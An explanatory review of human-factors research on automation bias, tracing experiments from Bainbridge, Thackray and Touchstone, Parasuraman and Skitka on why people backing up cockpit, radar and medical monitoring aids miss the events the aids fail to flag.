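# Why people stop monitoring when an automated aid does it, even after being warned and made responsible

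## What a human backup is expected to do

A monitoring aid is a system that detects events and alerts a person, who can also watch for them directly. Examples include collision warnings in aircraft and cars, hospital monitors that sound when a patient's pulse falls, and software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. None of these aids catches everything, so the organisations that install them usually ask the person to keep watching. People often miss the events that the aid fails to flag, even when they know that it can fail and that they are still responsible for watching.

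*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students sat, one at a time, at a computer running a rough imitation of a cockpit. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press a button before the gauge returned to normal by itself. Students had to press a different button when they passed a marker on the map. Half the students also had a monitoring aid in one corner of the screen, which announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was not completely reliable and could miss some events, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Over eight flights of a little more than eight minutes each, the aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average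 of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

Ignorance of the aid's limits does not explain the difference. When the experimenters asked afterwards how often the aid had announced an event, the students' average estimate was about 81%, and the true figure was 94%. They thought worse of the aid than it deserved. (An estimate given after the flights is only a rough guide to what a student believed during them, but it makes blind faith an unlikely explanation.)

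An unflagged event is one that needs a response but that the aid fails to announce. A person who fails to respond to one commits an omission error. A person who follows the aid's wrong advice although better information is available commits a commission error. For example, Skitka's aid sometimes reported that a gauge was in the red when it was plainly normal, and a student who pressed the button anyway made a commission error. Skitka and her colleagues classed both errors as automation bias, which means using an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself.

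An aid's reliability can mean the share of events it gets right or the share of its advice that is right. An aid that announces every real event but also gives a hundred false alarms has perfect reliability by the first measure and poor reliability by the second. In Skitka's experiment, both were about 94%. The share of events is the relevant measure for omission errors, because it determines how many events the person must find unaided.

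### Warning, duty and means

An employer who asks someone to back up an automated aid can warn them that it may fail, make them responsible for checking it, and give them the means to do so, but can do any of these without the others.

A warning tells a person that the aid can fail, and perhaps how often or in what way, but only a duty makes someone responsible for watching. The plainest such duty is primary responsibility, the instruction that the person, not the aid, must see that events are detected. Lawyers and regulators use the term human oversight for a person's assigned duty to watch an automated system and step in when it errs. To check the aid, the person needs primary indicators, which are gauges, maps, images or records that can be consulted without it, and enough time and knowledge to use them. Verification is checking the aid's output, or its silence, against these indicators.

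Each of these is of little use alone. If someone is told that an alarm is unreliable but has no gauge to check, they can only trust the alarm less in general. A person who can see the gauges clearly but has a different job may reasonably leave the monitoring to others.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck, describes operators who have a duty to monitor a computer but lack the means to do it. Suppose a plant installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than an operator can, and faster. The operator then cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the operator's judgement is a poor test of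 them. Bainbridge wrote, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." An omission error by such an operator is much better evidence about the design of the job than about the operator's diligence.

Skitka's students were better placed, because they had a warning and gauges that were always accurate. The ten-second limit and the joystick made checking harder, but students without an aid caught nearly all of the six events under the same conditions, so checking was feasible. The duty to check was less explicit. The training told students to respond whenever a gauge turned red and made no exception for events that the aid had not announced. In a later experiment with two-person crews, Skitka explicitly told both members that they were responsible for monitoring.

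It is less certain whether the students with an aid felt the duty was wholly theirs. Those who agreed in a questionnaire that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to make more omission errors. This is a correlation, so leaving the job to the aid may have caused the misses, or students who had looked at the gauges less may have been describing afterwards what they had done.

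An experiment can show that warnings fail only if the participants received a warning, and it can show that people neglect the primary indicators only if the participants could see those indicators.

### The arithmetic of backup

The case for putting a person behind an aid is the same as the case for a second lock on a door. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, pictured the defences of an aircraft as "a series of imperfect, cascaded filters", each of which may stop an error or let it through. An event goes wholly undetected only if it passes every filter. With one aid and one person:

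P(both miss) = P(aid misses) × P(person misses, given that the aid missed)

The last term is the conditional miss rate, the share of unflagged events that the person also misses. This rate may differ from the person's miss rate when working alone, but much of the confidence that people place in a human backup depends on assuming that the two are the same.

Suppose the aid misses 50 of 1,000 events, and a person working without an aid misses 4% of events. Suppose also that the person responds correctly to everything the aid announces.

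| Who is watching | Events missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Aid alone | 50 |
| Person alone | 40 |
| Aid and person, if the person still misses 4% of unflagged events | 2 |
| Aid and person, if the person misses 40% of unflagged events | 20 |

A designer who assumed a 4% miss rate for the human backup expects two missed events but gets twenty, because the backup misses ten times as many events as planned. The person and the aid together still miss half as many events as the person did alone, so a manager who looks only at the total will correctly conclude that the aid has helped.

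Both statements are true because the aid changes which events are missed. Alone, the person would have missed 38 of the 950 events that the aid flags, and the pair now catches those. The person would also have missed 2 of the 50 unflagged events, but now misses 20, which is 18 more. Overall, the pair catches 20 more events than the person alone would (38 minus 18). The pair would do worse than the person alone only if the person missed more than 80% of the unflagged events.

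A better aid can reduce the total number of missed events even if the person backing it up becomes less reliable. If the aid misses only 10 events in 1,000 and the person misses 80% of those, the total falls to 8. Judged by that total, the arrangement looks good, but it gives much less protection than before to anyone who relies on the person to catch what the aid misses.

In Skitka's study, students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, or about 41%, compared with 3% for students without an aid. Yet the students with the aid gave more correct responses over all 100 events, about 89 compared with about 84. The two sets of figures should not be combined, because the experimenters scored them differently. Any button press counted as noticing an unflagged event, but only the correct button counted toward the overall score.

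The conditional miss rate can exceed the person's ordinary miss rate for two reasons, which call for different remedies. First, some events are hard for everybody to detect. The software and the radiologist may both miss a faint tumour that the radiologist would also have missed without the software. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, centred their model of X-ray reading for cancer on this kind of correlation. They treated the reader and the computer as one system whose dependability rests partly on how far the two fail on different cases. Second, the aid's presence changes what the person does. For instance, they may search less where the aid has marked nothing.

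When people often miss the events that an aid also misses, they may have stopped monitoring, or the events may be hard to detect. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by giving the same events to people without the aid, as Skitka did. Her unaided students found the six events easy, so difficulty cannot explain the misses. Studies without this comparison cannot rule out that the aid and the person share a blind spot.

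Who bears the loss can matter as much as its size. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, pointed out that a medical aid might lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group, if the aid misleads readers on those patients' cases. They added that errors on rare and difficult cases may also be more harmful, in which case the total harm could grow while the number of errors fell. The harm from the 18 newly missed events in the invented example would then outweigh the benefit of the 38 newly caught.

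### What people believed before the experiments

Aviation called the problem complacency well before anyone had measured it. In 1976 the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report incidents to NASA, defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. This definition combines a feeling, a lapse in behaviour and a mistaken belief, and an incident report is poor evidence of the feeling. Researchers have since defined automation complacency in terms closer to observable behaviour, as checking an automated system less often than some standard requires, so that its failures go unnoticed. Choosing that standard has proved difficult.

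In 1981, Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation at the University of Miami, reported that more than half of 100 airline captains surveyed named complacency as a leading factor in accidents. The survey recorded the captains' opinions, so it doesn't show how often they were right. Wiener himself had doubts about the term, and the title of his paper asked whether it was useful for air safety. In 1993 he still listed complacency, along with fatigue, as a vague source of error, in contrast to well-defined mistakes such as landing on the wrong runway, for which a designer can devise a specific defence.

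Incident files seemed to support the captains. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites a later search of the same reporting system, in which 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. This figure is less informative than it looks, because an analyst who suspects over-reliance because a crew overlooked something has nearly assumed a failure of vigilance already. Incident files also leave out flights on which a crew noticed the fault in time and had nothing to report, so they cannot be used to calculate how often crews miss a fault when one occurs.

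Wiener's field studies with Renwick Curry suggested that automation changed the kind of error people made and possibly made the consequences worse. Many in the industry, he recalled, had assumed it would remove human error by replacing fallible people with unerring devices. However, he also reported a simulator comparison that found no significant difference in the severity of errors between crews in an older DC-9 and crews in its computerised relative, the MD-88.

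Bainbridge gave the fullest argument for doubting the human backup. She concluded from watch-keeping experiments, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth had summarised in 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to watch for rare abnormalities, but the same operator must then notice when the alarm itself is not working, which is also a rare event. Bainbridge expected the operator to do this badly if the automation had run acceptably for a long time. Requiring a written log would not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

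Skitka's experiment shows how an aid can produce the conditions that worried Bainbridge. Students without an aid had to find 100 events in about 67 minutes, or one every 40 seconds. Students with the aid had the same gauge movements to monitor over the same period, but only six events depended on their own watching, about one every eleven minutes. A more reliable aid would leave even fewer events for them to catch.

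Bainbridge saw no easy solution. Making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert would teach them to distrust it. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training. All this was inference, since Mackworth's watchers had no automated aid and Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own in which people had one. The operator she described also learns about the automation mainly by using it over long periods in which it works well. She did not consider whether a plain warning at the outset would make that operator look at the gauges more often.

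## The first laboratory tests of people watching automation, 1989–2005

In the 1980s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, was planning software that would alert controllers to possible conflicts between aircraft. Its planners accepted that the software would miss some conflicts and expected controllers to stay alert for those. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), of the FAA's medical research institute, tested whether people would do so in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*. They predicted that people with an aid would search less and less as a session went on.

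Forty university students with no air traffic training each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labeled with its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths. The students had to find any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path and judge whether a conflict was likely. They also had to respond when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which meant its altitude equipment had failed.

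Half the students had a monitoring aid that displayed an alert when it detected two aircraft at the same altitude. The experimenters warned them that it would probably miss a few pairs and told them that backing it up was an important part of their task. They could check for themselves, because the altitudes were always on the screen and each pair lasted 90 seconds. Over the two hours, the aid announced 22 of 24 pairs, missing one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

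Students with the aid missed 5 of the 40 unflagged pairs (12.5%), and students without it missed 4 of 40 (10%). The aid slowed students down at first. Those with it took an average of 28 seconds to find the first unflagged pair, twice as long as those without it. Near the end, students with the aid averaged 26 seconds and those without it averaged 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

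The result is less reassuring than the detection counts suggest, because the students had 90 seconds to respond. With only 20 seconds, some of the slow detections would have become omission errors. And with only two unflagged events per person, the experiment could have failed to detect a rise of ten percentage points in the miss rate.

Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students kept watching because they saw themselves as the computer's backup. Students in both groups reported similar effort and attentiveness. This fits the explanation but does not test it, because every student who had the aid had also heard the instruction. The task itself may have been enough to keep them looking. The Xs appeared in the same place as the altitudes, so a student looking for Xs could also see the altitudes that would reveal an unflagged pair. The students also had no other work to draw them away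 from the radar screen.

### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people worked through four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the first experiment, participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, while automation monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure of what appears to be this experiment, which had 24 participants.

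The pointer on each gauge normally fluctuated around the centre of its scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of the pointers shifted away from the centre, which counted as a malfunction. If the automation detected the shift, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shift and press the right key, which immediately returned the pointer to the centre. Otherwise, the malfunction cleared by itself when the ten seconds were up.

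Participants first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, with instructions to give them equal attention. The experimenters then told them that the computer would take over the gauges, so they should focus on tracking and fuel. They also warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable, and told them to supervise it and respond to any malfunction it missed. Participants could still see the gauges clearly. The warning, as recorded in the 1992 report, included no failure rate.

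Reliability here means the share of malfunctions that the automation detected. For some participants it was constant, at either 14 of 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the others it alternated between these two levels from block to block. The experimenters based their prediction on the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that encountering it again in the same form reinforces the view. They expected constant reliability to encourage such a view, even if the automation often failed, and varying reliability to discourage it.

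Participants detected 33% of the unflagged malfunctions when reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. Those with varying reliability did not respond more slowly or do worse at tracking.

People who monitored the gauges by hand detected more than 70% of malfunctions, according to Gouraud and colleagues. Participants whose automation had constant reliability therefore missed more than twice as large a share. This comparison is rougher than Skitka's, because people monitoring by hand had 16 malfunctions to find in ten minutes, whereas people with the automation had two or seven, and rarer events may be easier to miss. The comparison between constant and varying reliability does not have this weakness, because the average number of unflagged malfunctions was the same in both conditions.

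Surprisingly, participants whose automation always detected 56.25% of malfunctions did no better than those whose automation always detected 87.5%. The less reliable aid missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes, which gave its users many chances to discover that it was poor, but they could learn only from the misses they noticed. The subgroups were also small (about six people each, if the experimenters divided participants evenly), so the experiment could have missed a real difference. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites another experiment in which people did detect more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who monitored by hand.

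The level of reliability did greatly affect how many malfunctions the person and the computer caught together. If participants caught a third of the unflagged malfunctions at either level, the combined total with the better automation would have been nearly 15 of every 16 malfunctions, or about 92%. With the worse automation it would have been about 11, or 71%. That is close to what people managed by hand, so the worse automation improved the result little or not at all, even though it detected more than half of the malfunctions itself.

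The experimenters switched the automation off for the last twenty minutes to imitate a complete breakdown. Participants whose automation had kept a constant level of reliability then detected more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the others. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that a breakdown could cause the same trouble with automation that was at least 99% reliable, though they had tested nothing above 87.5%.

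### Why other work mattered

The 1989 and 1993 experiments differed in several ways at once, and any of them might explain the different results.

| | Thackray and Touchstone | Parasuraman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Other work | Only on the same radar screen | Tracking and fuel management in separate windows |
| Time to respond | 90 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Unflagged events | 2 in two hours | 2 or 7 every ten minutes |
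| Share missed with the aid | 12.5% | 67% (constant reliability), 18% (varying) |
| Share missed without the aid | 10% | Under 30% |

In their second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the tracking and fuel tasks, so participants only had to monitor the gauges. Participants then detected nearly all the malfunctions the automation missed, whether its reliability was constant or varied. Evidently, the malfunctions were clear enough and lasted long enough for a person with no other task to catch them.

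This result also counts against boredom as the main cause, since participants with no other work should have been the most bored. However, the gauges were much busier than a power station's alarm panel on an ordinary night, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who wait weeks for something to happen.

Another experiment in the 1992 report fits the same account. When automation took over either the tracking or the fuel task, people monitoring the gauges by hand responded to them faster than when they did all three tasks by hand. They may also have been more accurate, but that improvement fell just short of the usual standard of significance and faded with practice. Only six people worked under each arrangement.

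The same participants had to note oddities in the automation's behaviour and report them after the session. They reported 50% of the slow drifts when the computer did the tracking, 40% of its delayed reactions when it monitored the gauges, and only 25% of its delays in switching off pumps when it managed the fuel. They reported from memory, so they may have noticed other oddities and forgotten them. But people can neglect automated tracking and fuel management as well as automated gauge monitoring.

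If other work draws attention away from monitoring, an employer could preserve the human backup by giving the person who monitors the automation nothing else to do. But that would defeat one of the usual reasons for installing the automation, which is to free people for other tasks.

### Practice, rare failures and expertise

The 1993 participants were not pilots, they had practised for ten minutes, and their automation failed far more often than any airline would tolerate. Any of these facts could mean that the result does not matter outside the laboratory, and later experimenters tested all three. Members of the original group did most of this work, so it provides little independent confirmation.

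Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once in a session. This is closer to how real equipment behaves than two or seven failures every ten minutes, and participants had no earlier failure to learn from. People who had the other tasks to do often missed the failure, so the complacency effect did not depend on a very unreliable aid. The experiment measured how many people missed a single failure, so it cannot show how consistently any one person would miss others.

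Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman (2001) gave participants up to 60 minutes of practice, but the longer practice did not solve the problem. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. But an hour is short by professional standards, and practicing a task is different from practicing how to catch the automation's failures, which other researchers later tried.

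Testing professionals is a stronger test of the effect. Singh and colleagues (1998) and Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found it in pilots, who had spent far more than an hour reading instruments. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found it in air traffic controllers, some of whom missed a conflict that an automated aid had failed to announce. Thackray and Touchstone's untrained students had mostly caught this kind of event. Expertise may still reduce misses, since we can't tell from a study of experts alone how much worse beginners would have done.

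Another possible explanation is that certain people trust machines too readily. In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire intended to identify them. One of its statements was that automatic landing systems had made air travel safer. Merritt and colleagues objected that the questionnaire mostly measured trust, whereas a busy person may neglect a machine without especially trusting it. They wrote new questions about monitoring automation under pressure and gave them to 475 people online, who also said how often they would check an automated system in various imaginary situations. Attitudes to monitoring predicted these answers moderately well (a correlation of 0.42 in magnitude), and better than the older questionnaire did. But the answers were statements of intention, and many of the participants who missed malfunctions in the laboratory may also have intended to check.

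### What people looked at and what they noticed

Gaze recordings measure checking more directly. Metzger and Parasuraman found that controllers who missed the unflagged conflict had looked less at the radar, their primary indicator, than controllers who detected it. Merritt and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. Gouraud and colleagues add that people look at the raw information less often when automation is running than when they work by hand.

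In the flight simulation, the tracking task held people's gaze, so Singh and colleagues (1997) moved the automated monitoring task to the centre of the screen. Participants still missed its failures. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the monitoring display on the tracking task, so that a person following the target was also looking towards the gauges. This did not restore detection either.

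An eye tracker records where the eyes point, but a person can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Less looking goes with more misses because someone who never looks at the radar will miss a conflict that appears only there. Someone who does look can still miss the conflict if they are attending to the tracking target. Merritt and colleagues likewise took the two display experiments as evidence that attention had moved from the automated task to the manual ones.

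The controllers' gaze results are correlations, so they leave some doubt about cause. A controller struggling with other traffic might both look less at the relevant part of the radar and miss the conflict. The display experiments are better evidence of cause because the experimenters changed the display's position themselves. They also show why a supervisor cannot tell whether someone is monitoring properly just by checking that the person is facing the screen.

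Gouraud and colleagues propose that some of the attention freed by automation goes to thoughts unrelated to the work. This may well happen in a quiet cockpit on a long flight. It explains the 1993 results less well, because participants with only the gauges to watch had the most opportunity to daydream but still detected nearly everything.

### What the warnings and the duty contributed

Thackray and Touchstone's students and the participants in the 1992 report all knew that their aid could fail and had been told to catch what it missed. The students caught most of the events their aid didn't flag, but the 1992 participants whose aid had constant reliability missed most of theirs. A general warning and an explicit duty therefore don't guarantee good monitoring when someone has other work to do. They may still help, but neither experiment tested this, because neither included people who had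 the same aid and the same work without the warning or without the duty.

The experimenters had also told participants to focus on tracking and fuel, so a participant who seldom looked at the gauges could claim to be following instructions. Participants were told to supervise the automation, but not how often to look or how much tracking accuracy to give up for it. Researchers later disputed whether infrequent checking under such instructions is neglect or good sense.

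Participants whose automation varied in reliability heard the same instruction as those whose automation had constant reliability, yet they caught 82% of the unflagged malfunctions. The difference between these two groups must have come from their experience of the automation. But the instruction could explain part of the gap between the constant-reliability group and people monitoring by hand, who had no reason to treat the gauges as less important than the other two tasks.

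The warnings were also vague. "Not completely reliable" could describe automation that misses one malfunction in a thousand or seven in sixteen, and it doesn't indicate when a failure is likely. Merritt and colleagues report that people are especially likely to neglect a reliable system when nobody has explained its behaviour to them. A more informative warning might therefore work better than the ones in these experiments. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary what people are told while keeping the aid, the gauges and the competing work the same.

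## Experiments in which people were told the aid could fail, 1992–1999

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied how an automated aid changes the way people look for information. In their main experiment with students, participants received a general warning that the aid could fail and also knew which instruments they could always trust.

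### The wrong engine

An earlier simulator study, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), had suggested that automation might discourage people from looking. Crews handled an engine shutdown using either a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. By Skitka's later account, they had to decide which of two engines was more badly damaged. Automated monitoring equipment indicated severe damage to one engine, while the traditional instruments suggested that the other was the source of the problem.

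In *Electronic checklists* (1991), Degani and Palmer tested two designs in a NASA simulator. One required the crew to confirm each completed step, while the other detected completed steps and marked them off automatically.

In 2000 the trade publication Aviation Today reported that 75% of crews with self-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. These figures appear to come from the engine study. The groups were probably very small, because Degani and Palmer used only twelve crews, all from one airline. If the same twelve faced the damaged engines in three equal groups, the percentages represent three crews out of four and one out of four.

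Mosier and colleagues concluded that automatic checklists discourage crews from gathering information, because crews rely on the checklist instead of looking at the system itself. They concluded the same about crews who worked from memory, without a checklist. The cause may therefore be anything, automated or not, that spares people the need to look. But the study compared checklists, not warnings, so it cannot show whether a crew that expected errors would have looked harder.

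### Eighty students and a warning

Mosier and Skitka had assumed in their earlier work that people watch less closely when they have an aid. They then tested that assumption by adding a group that had no aid. Skitka reported the experiment to NASA in 1998, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999).

These were the 80 students described at the start. Of their 100 events, 56 involved a single gauge entering its red zone, 22 involved three gauges doing so together, and 22 were map markers called waypoints. Each kind of event required a different response. The aid failed to announce two events of each kind, six in all, and gave a wrong instruction for another six, so it was correct for 88 of the 100. The students had two five-minute practice runs and learned after each how well they had done.

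Accounts of the warning differ slightly. Skitka's NASA report says the experimenters called the aid not completely reliable. Aviation Today, which covered the published paper, says they called it highly reliable but not infallible. Both versions are warnings, but a student could reasonably take "highly reliable" as permission to look less often.

Skitka's report is inconsistent about whether participants were told they had a duty to check. She concluded that people miss unflagged events even after being trained that they are "primarily responsible for making all decisions", but her description of the training for this experiment includes no such instruction. She noted elsewhere that the group's earlier participants had learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, but not that they must. The experiment is therefore a better test of a warning combined with good instruments than of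 an explicit duty to verify.

### What the backup was worth

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unflagged events, compared with 3% for students without it. The aid itself missed 6% of all events, so the backup formula gives:

Expected, if students watch as well with the aid as without it: 0.06 × 0.03 = 0.0018, or about 0.2 missed events per hundred

Observed: 0.06 × 0.41 = 0.024, or about 2.4 missed events per hundred

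A designer who tested the students without the aid and assumed they would watch just as well with it would have underestimated the number of missed events by a factor of about 14.

The aid also offered little improvement over a student working alone. Students without it missed about 3% of all events, while a student who had the aid and responded to everything it announced would have missed 2.4%. If students had missed more than half of the events the aid failed to announce, adding it would have increased the total number of missed events. The 3% is a rough figure because it rests on about seven misses by 40 students. If the true rate were 2%, students with the aid would have done worse than students without it.

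Students with the aid scored higher overall, 88.67 against 83.68, probably mostly because it told them which button to press. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students without it responded correctly to 71.85, or 82%, and students with it to 83.03, or 94%. But students without the aid noticed 97% of the six test events, where any button press counted as noticing. If they noticed the other events about as often, they lost most of their points by pressing the wrong button, and the aid may have done little to help students notice events.

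The overall scores seem to have counted any response to an unflagged event as correct, although Skitka defined them as the total number of correct responses. Students with the aid gave 83.03 correct responses to ordinary events, noticed 3.56 unflagged events and resisted 2.08 wrong instructions, which add up to exactly their overall score of 88.67. For students without the aid, the same sum matches their overall score only if they received full marks for the six events with wrong instructions, even though they never saw those instructions. The comparison may therefore slightly understate how much the aid helped.

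In the abstract of the published paper, Skitka and colleagues wrote that participants without an aid outperformed those with one "on a monitoring task". This is true of the six events that the aid did not flag. The aid did not make performance worse overall, though someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that it did.

In the discussion section of her NASA report, Skitka put the aided students' accuracy on the six unflagged events at 65%, but their average of 2.44 misses means that they noticed 59%. Aviation Today reported that the students missed 41% of these events, which agrees with the average, and that they followed 65% of the wrong instructions. They followed an average of 3.92 out of six, which is 65%. Skitka most likely used her figure for commission errors in a sentence about omission errors, and 59% is the correct figure.

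The students' obedience to wrong instructions is a useful contrast. Only one of the 39 students in this analysis followed none of the six, and nine followed them all. To check an instruction, a student needed only to glance at a gauge or the map at a known moment. To check the aid's silence, a student had to keep looking, with no cue that anything was wrong. Checking an instruction seems much easier, yet students failed at it more often, so the labour of constant watching cannot be the whole explanation. (An instruction also suggests a quick response that a student can make before looking, whereas silence suggests none.)

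The students with the aid also seemed to gain little from watching the gauges less. They did not follow the moving target significantly better than the others, and they reported the same difficulty and effort. If they had watched the gauges less in order to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved, although the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

### What the students thought of the aid

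The students had understood the warning. All those with the aid recalled that the gauges and map were accurate. Three of the 40 said the aid was completely reliable, but those three estimated elsewhere in the questionnaire that it had sometimes failed.

Students with the aid estimated on average that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They probably did not reach this low estimate by counting failures, because they noticed an average of between three and four events that the aid missed, which would suggest a reliability of about 96%. The warning may have lowered their opinion of the aid without changing how often they looked at the gauges, although people also often overestimate a failure rate when they remember a few failures.

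Individual students' opinions of the aid varied with their errors, but Skitka's text and table give opposite directions for the relationship. In the text, she wrote that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. In the table, students who thought the aid had missed more events made fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.32, just short of significance) and fewer commission errors (−0.28). Students who thought it had given more wrong instructions also made fewer errors of both kinds (−0.35 and −0.44).

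The table is more likely to be right. Skitka measured perceived reliability by the estimated share of failures, so a high score means that a student considered the aid unreliable, and the direction is easy to reverse by mistake. The table also fits her finding that students who believed the aid made their responses more accurate committed more errors (0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors).

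Students who trusted the aid less tended to perform better, but this does not prove that distrust made them check. Students who caught an event the aid had not flagged saw that it had failed, while those who missed the event usually had no way of knowing. Good monitoring would therefore lower students' trust in the aid even if trust had no effect on monitoring.

Students who believed more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). Squaring these correlations shows that the belief could statistically account for about 19% of the variation between students in omission errors and 44% in commission errors. The students who felt relieved of responsibility may also have been largely the same ones who thought the aid made them accurate, and a sample of 39 is too small to separate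 the two beliefs with confidence.

According to Aviation Today, Skitka and her colleagues suggested that people prefer the least mental effort, put less work into a shared task, feel less responsible for it, and obey sources that seem to have authority. The correlations with responsibility are consistent with students treating the aid as a colleague who shared the job. Obedience to authority explains commission errors better than omission errors, because when the aid gives no message, there is no instruction to obey. Saving effort could explain both kinds of error, but if students were saving effort, they were not aware of it, since they reported trying as hard as the others.

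### Whether people fail to look or fail to believe

A student who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the aid instead. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with three further studies, in which students read about a computer and gauges that gave conflicting readings and chose what to do. The description included both readings, so the students did not have to look for either.

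In a study by Skitka, 70 students imagined flying an airliner after a loud bang. The computer indicated a fire in one engine, but the gauges showed that engine as normal and the other as failing. Students made 18 choices about which engine to turn off, while Skitka varied the distance to the nearest airport and the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges (50%, 80% or 90% for each). She scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students had no general preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability.

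The other two studies, about a car that might be overheating (69 students) and a nuclear reactor (61 students), also had averages close to zero. Individual students leaned one way or the other. In the airliner study they formed two clusters, one mildly favouring the computer and the other the gauges. Skitka also gave the students personality questionnaires, but a different trait was associated with favouring the computer in each study. She tested many traits, so these results could easily be due to chance.

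The car and reactor studies are more relevant to omission errors, because half the students faced a version of an unflagged event. In the reactor study, for example, the gauges showed a coolant failure, but the computer raised no alarm and, when asked to check again, reported that all was well. Another group saw normal gauges but got an alarm from the computer. Students followed the gauges in about 69% of choices when only the gauges showed trouble, and the computer in about 68% when only the computer did. These percentages are calculated from average scores of −0.38 and 0.36, respectively.

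Participants tended to act on whichever source reported a problem. This tendency was stronger when failing to shut down the reactor might release radiation. In the car study, students preferred to stop only when they could stop in a safe neighbourhood. The lack of a warning from the computer had no special influence on people who could see a worrying gauge reading.

Skitka concluded that people make both kinds of error mainly because they fail to look. This is plausible, but the scenario studies do not show where anyone looked during the flight task. In those studies, people chose actions on paper, were given exact reliabilities and had no joystick to hold, whereas the flight task was an hour of simulated flying. The flight experiment did not record eye movements either, so its results could not distinguish a student who never looked at a gauge from one who saw it in the red and waited more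 than ten seconds for the aid to confirm it. Both would have counted as missing the event.

Skitka considered it encouraging that people did not automatically dismiss the gauges, because designers could then reduce errors by making the gauges easier to notice. This should be simpler for commission errors, because a designer can display the relevant gauge reading beside each instruction, so that the person sees both before acting. That method doesn't work when the aid fails to detect an event, because the aid then gives no instruction.

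### Airline pilots in the simulator

The student results might have reflected inexperience or indifference to an imaginary aircraft. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested professional pilots of airliners with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace many of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco using displays that Aviation Today described as very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The automation sometimes failed without alerting them, and the alerting system once displayed a false engine-fire warning.

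The pilots missed about 55% of the unflagged events. This figure cannot be compared with the students' 41%, because the events were different and no group of pilots flew without the automation. The study shows that professional experience does not prevent omission errors. How many of those errors the automation caused is unknown, since some of the events may simply have been hard to notice.

Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five indicators besides the warning message would show an engine fire. When the false fire warning appeared, virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway, according to Aviation Today. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

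The pilots' memories may help to explain this. When they described how they had made their decisions, they often "remembered" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot who sincerely recalls confirming signs will not think he skipped the check, so questionnaires and debriefings are poor evidence of whether someone verified an aid's output. This casts further doubt on the incident reports first used to look for complacency in aviation. A pilot may also learn little from an error if he remembers having checked.

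The experimenters also tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In a later analysis, pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, reported the same pattern in a parallel experiment with students.

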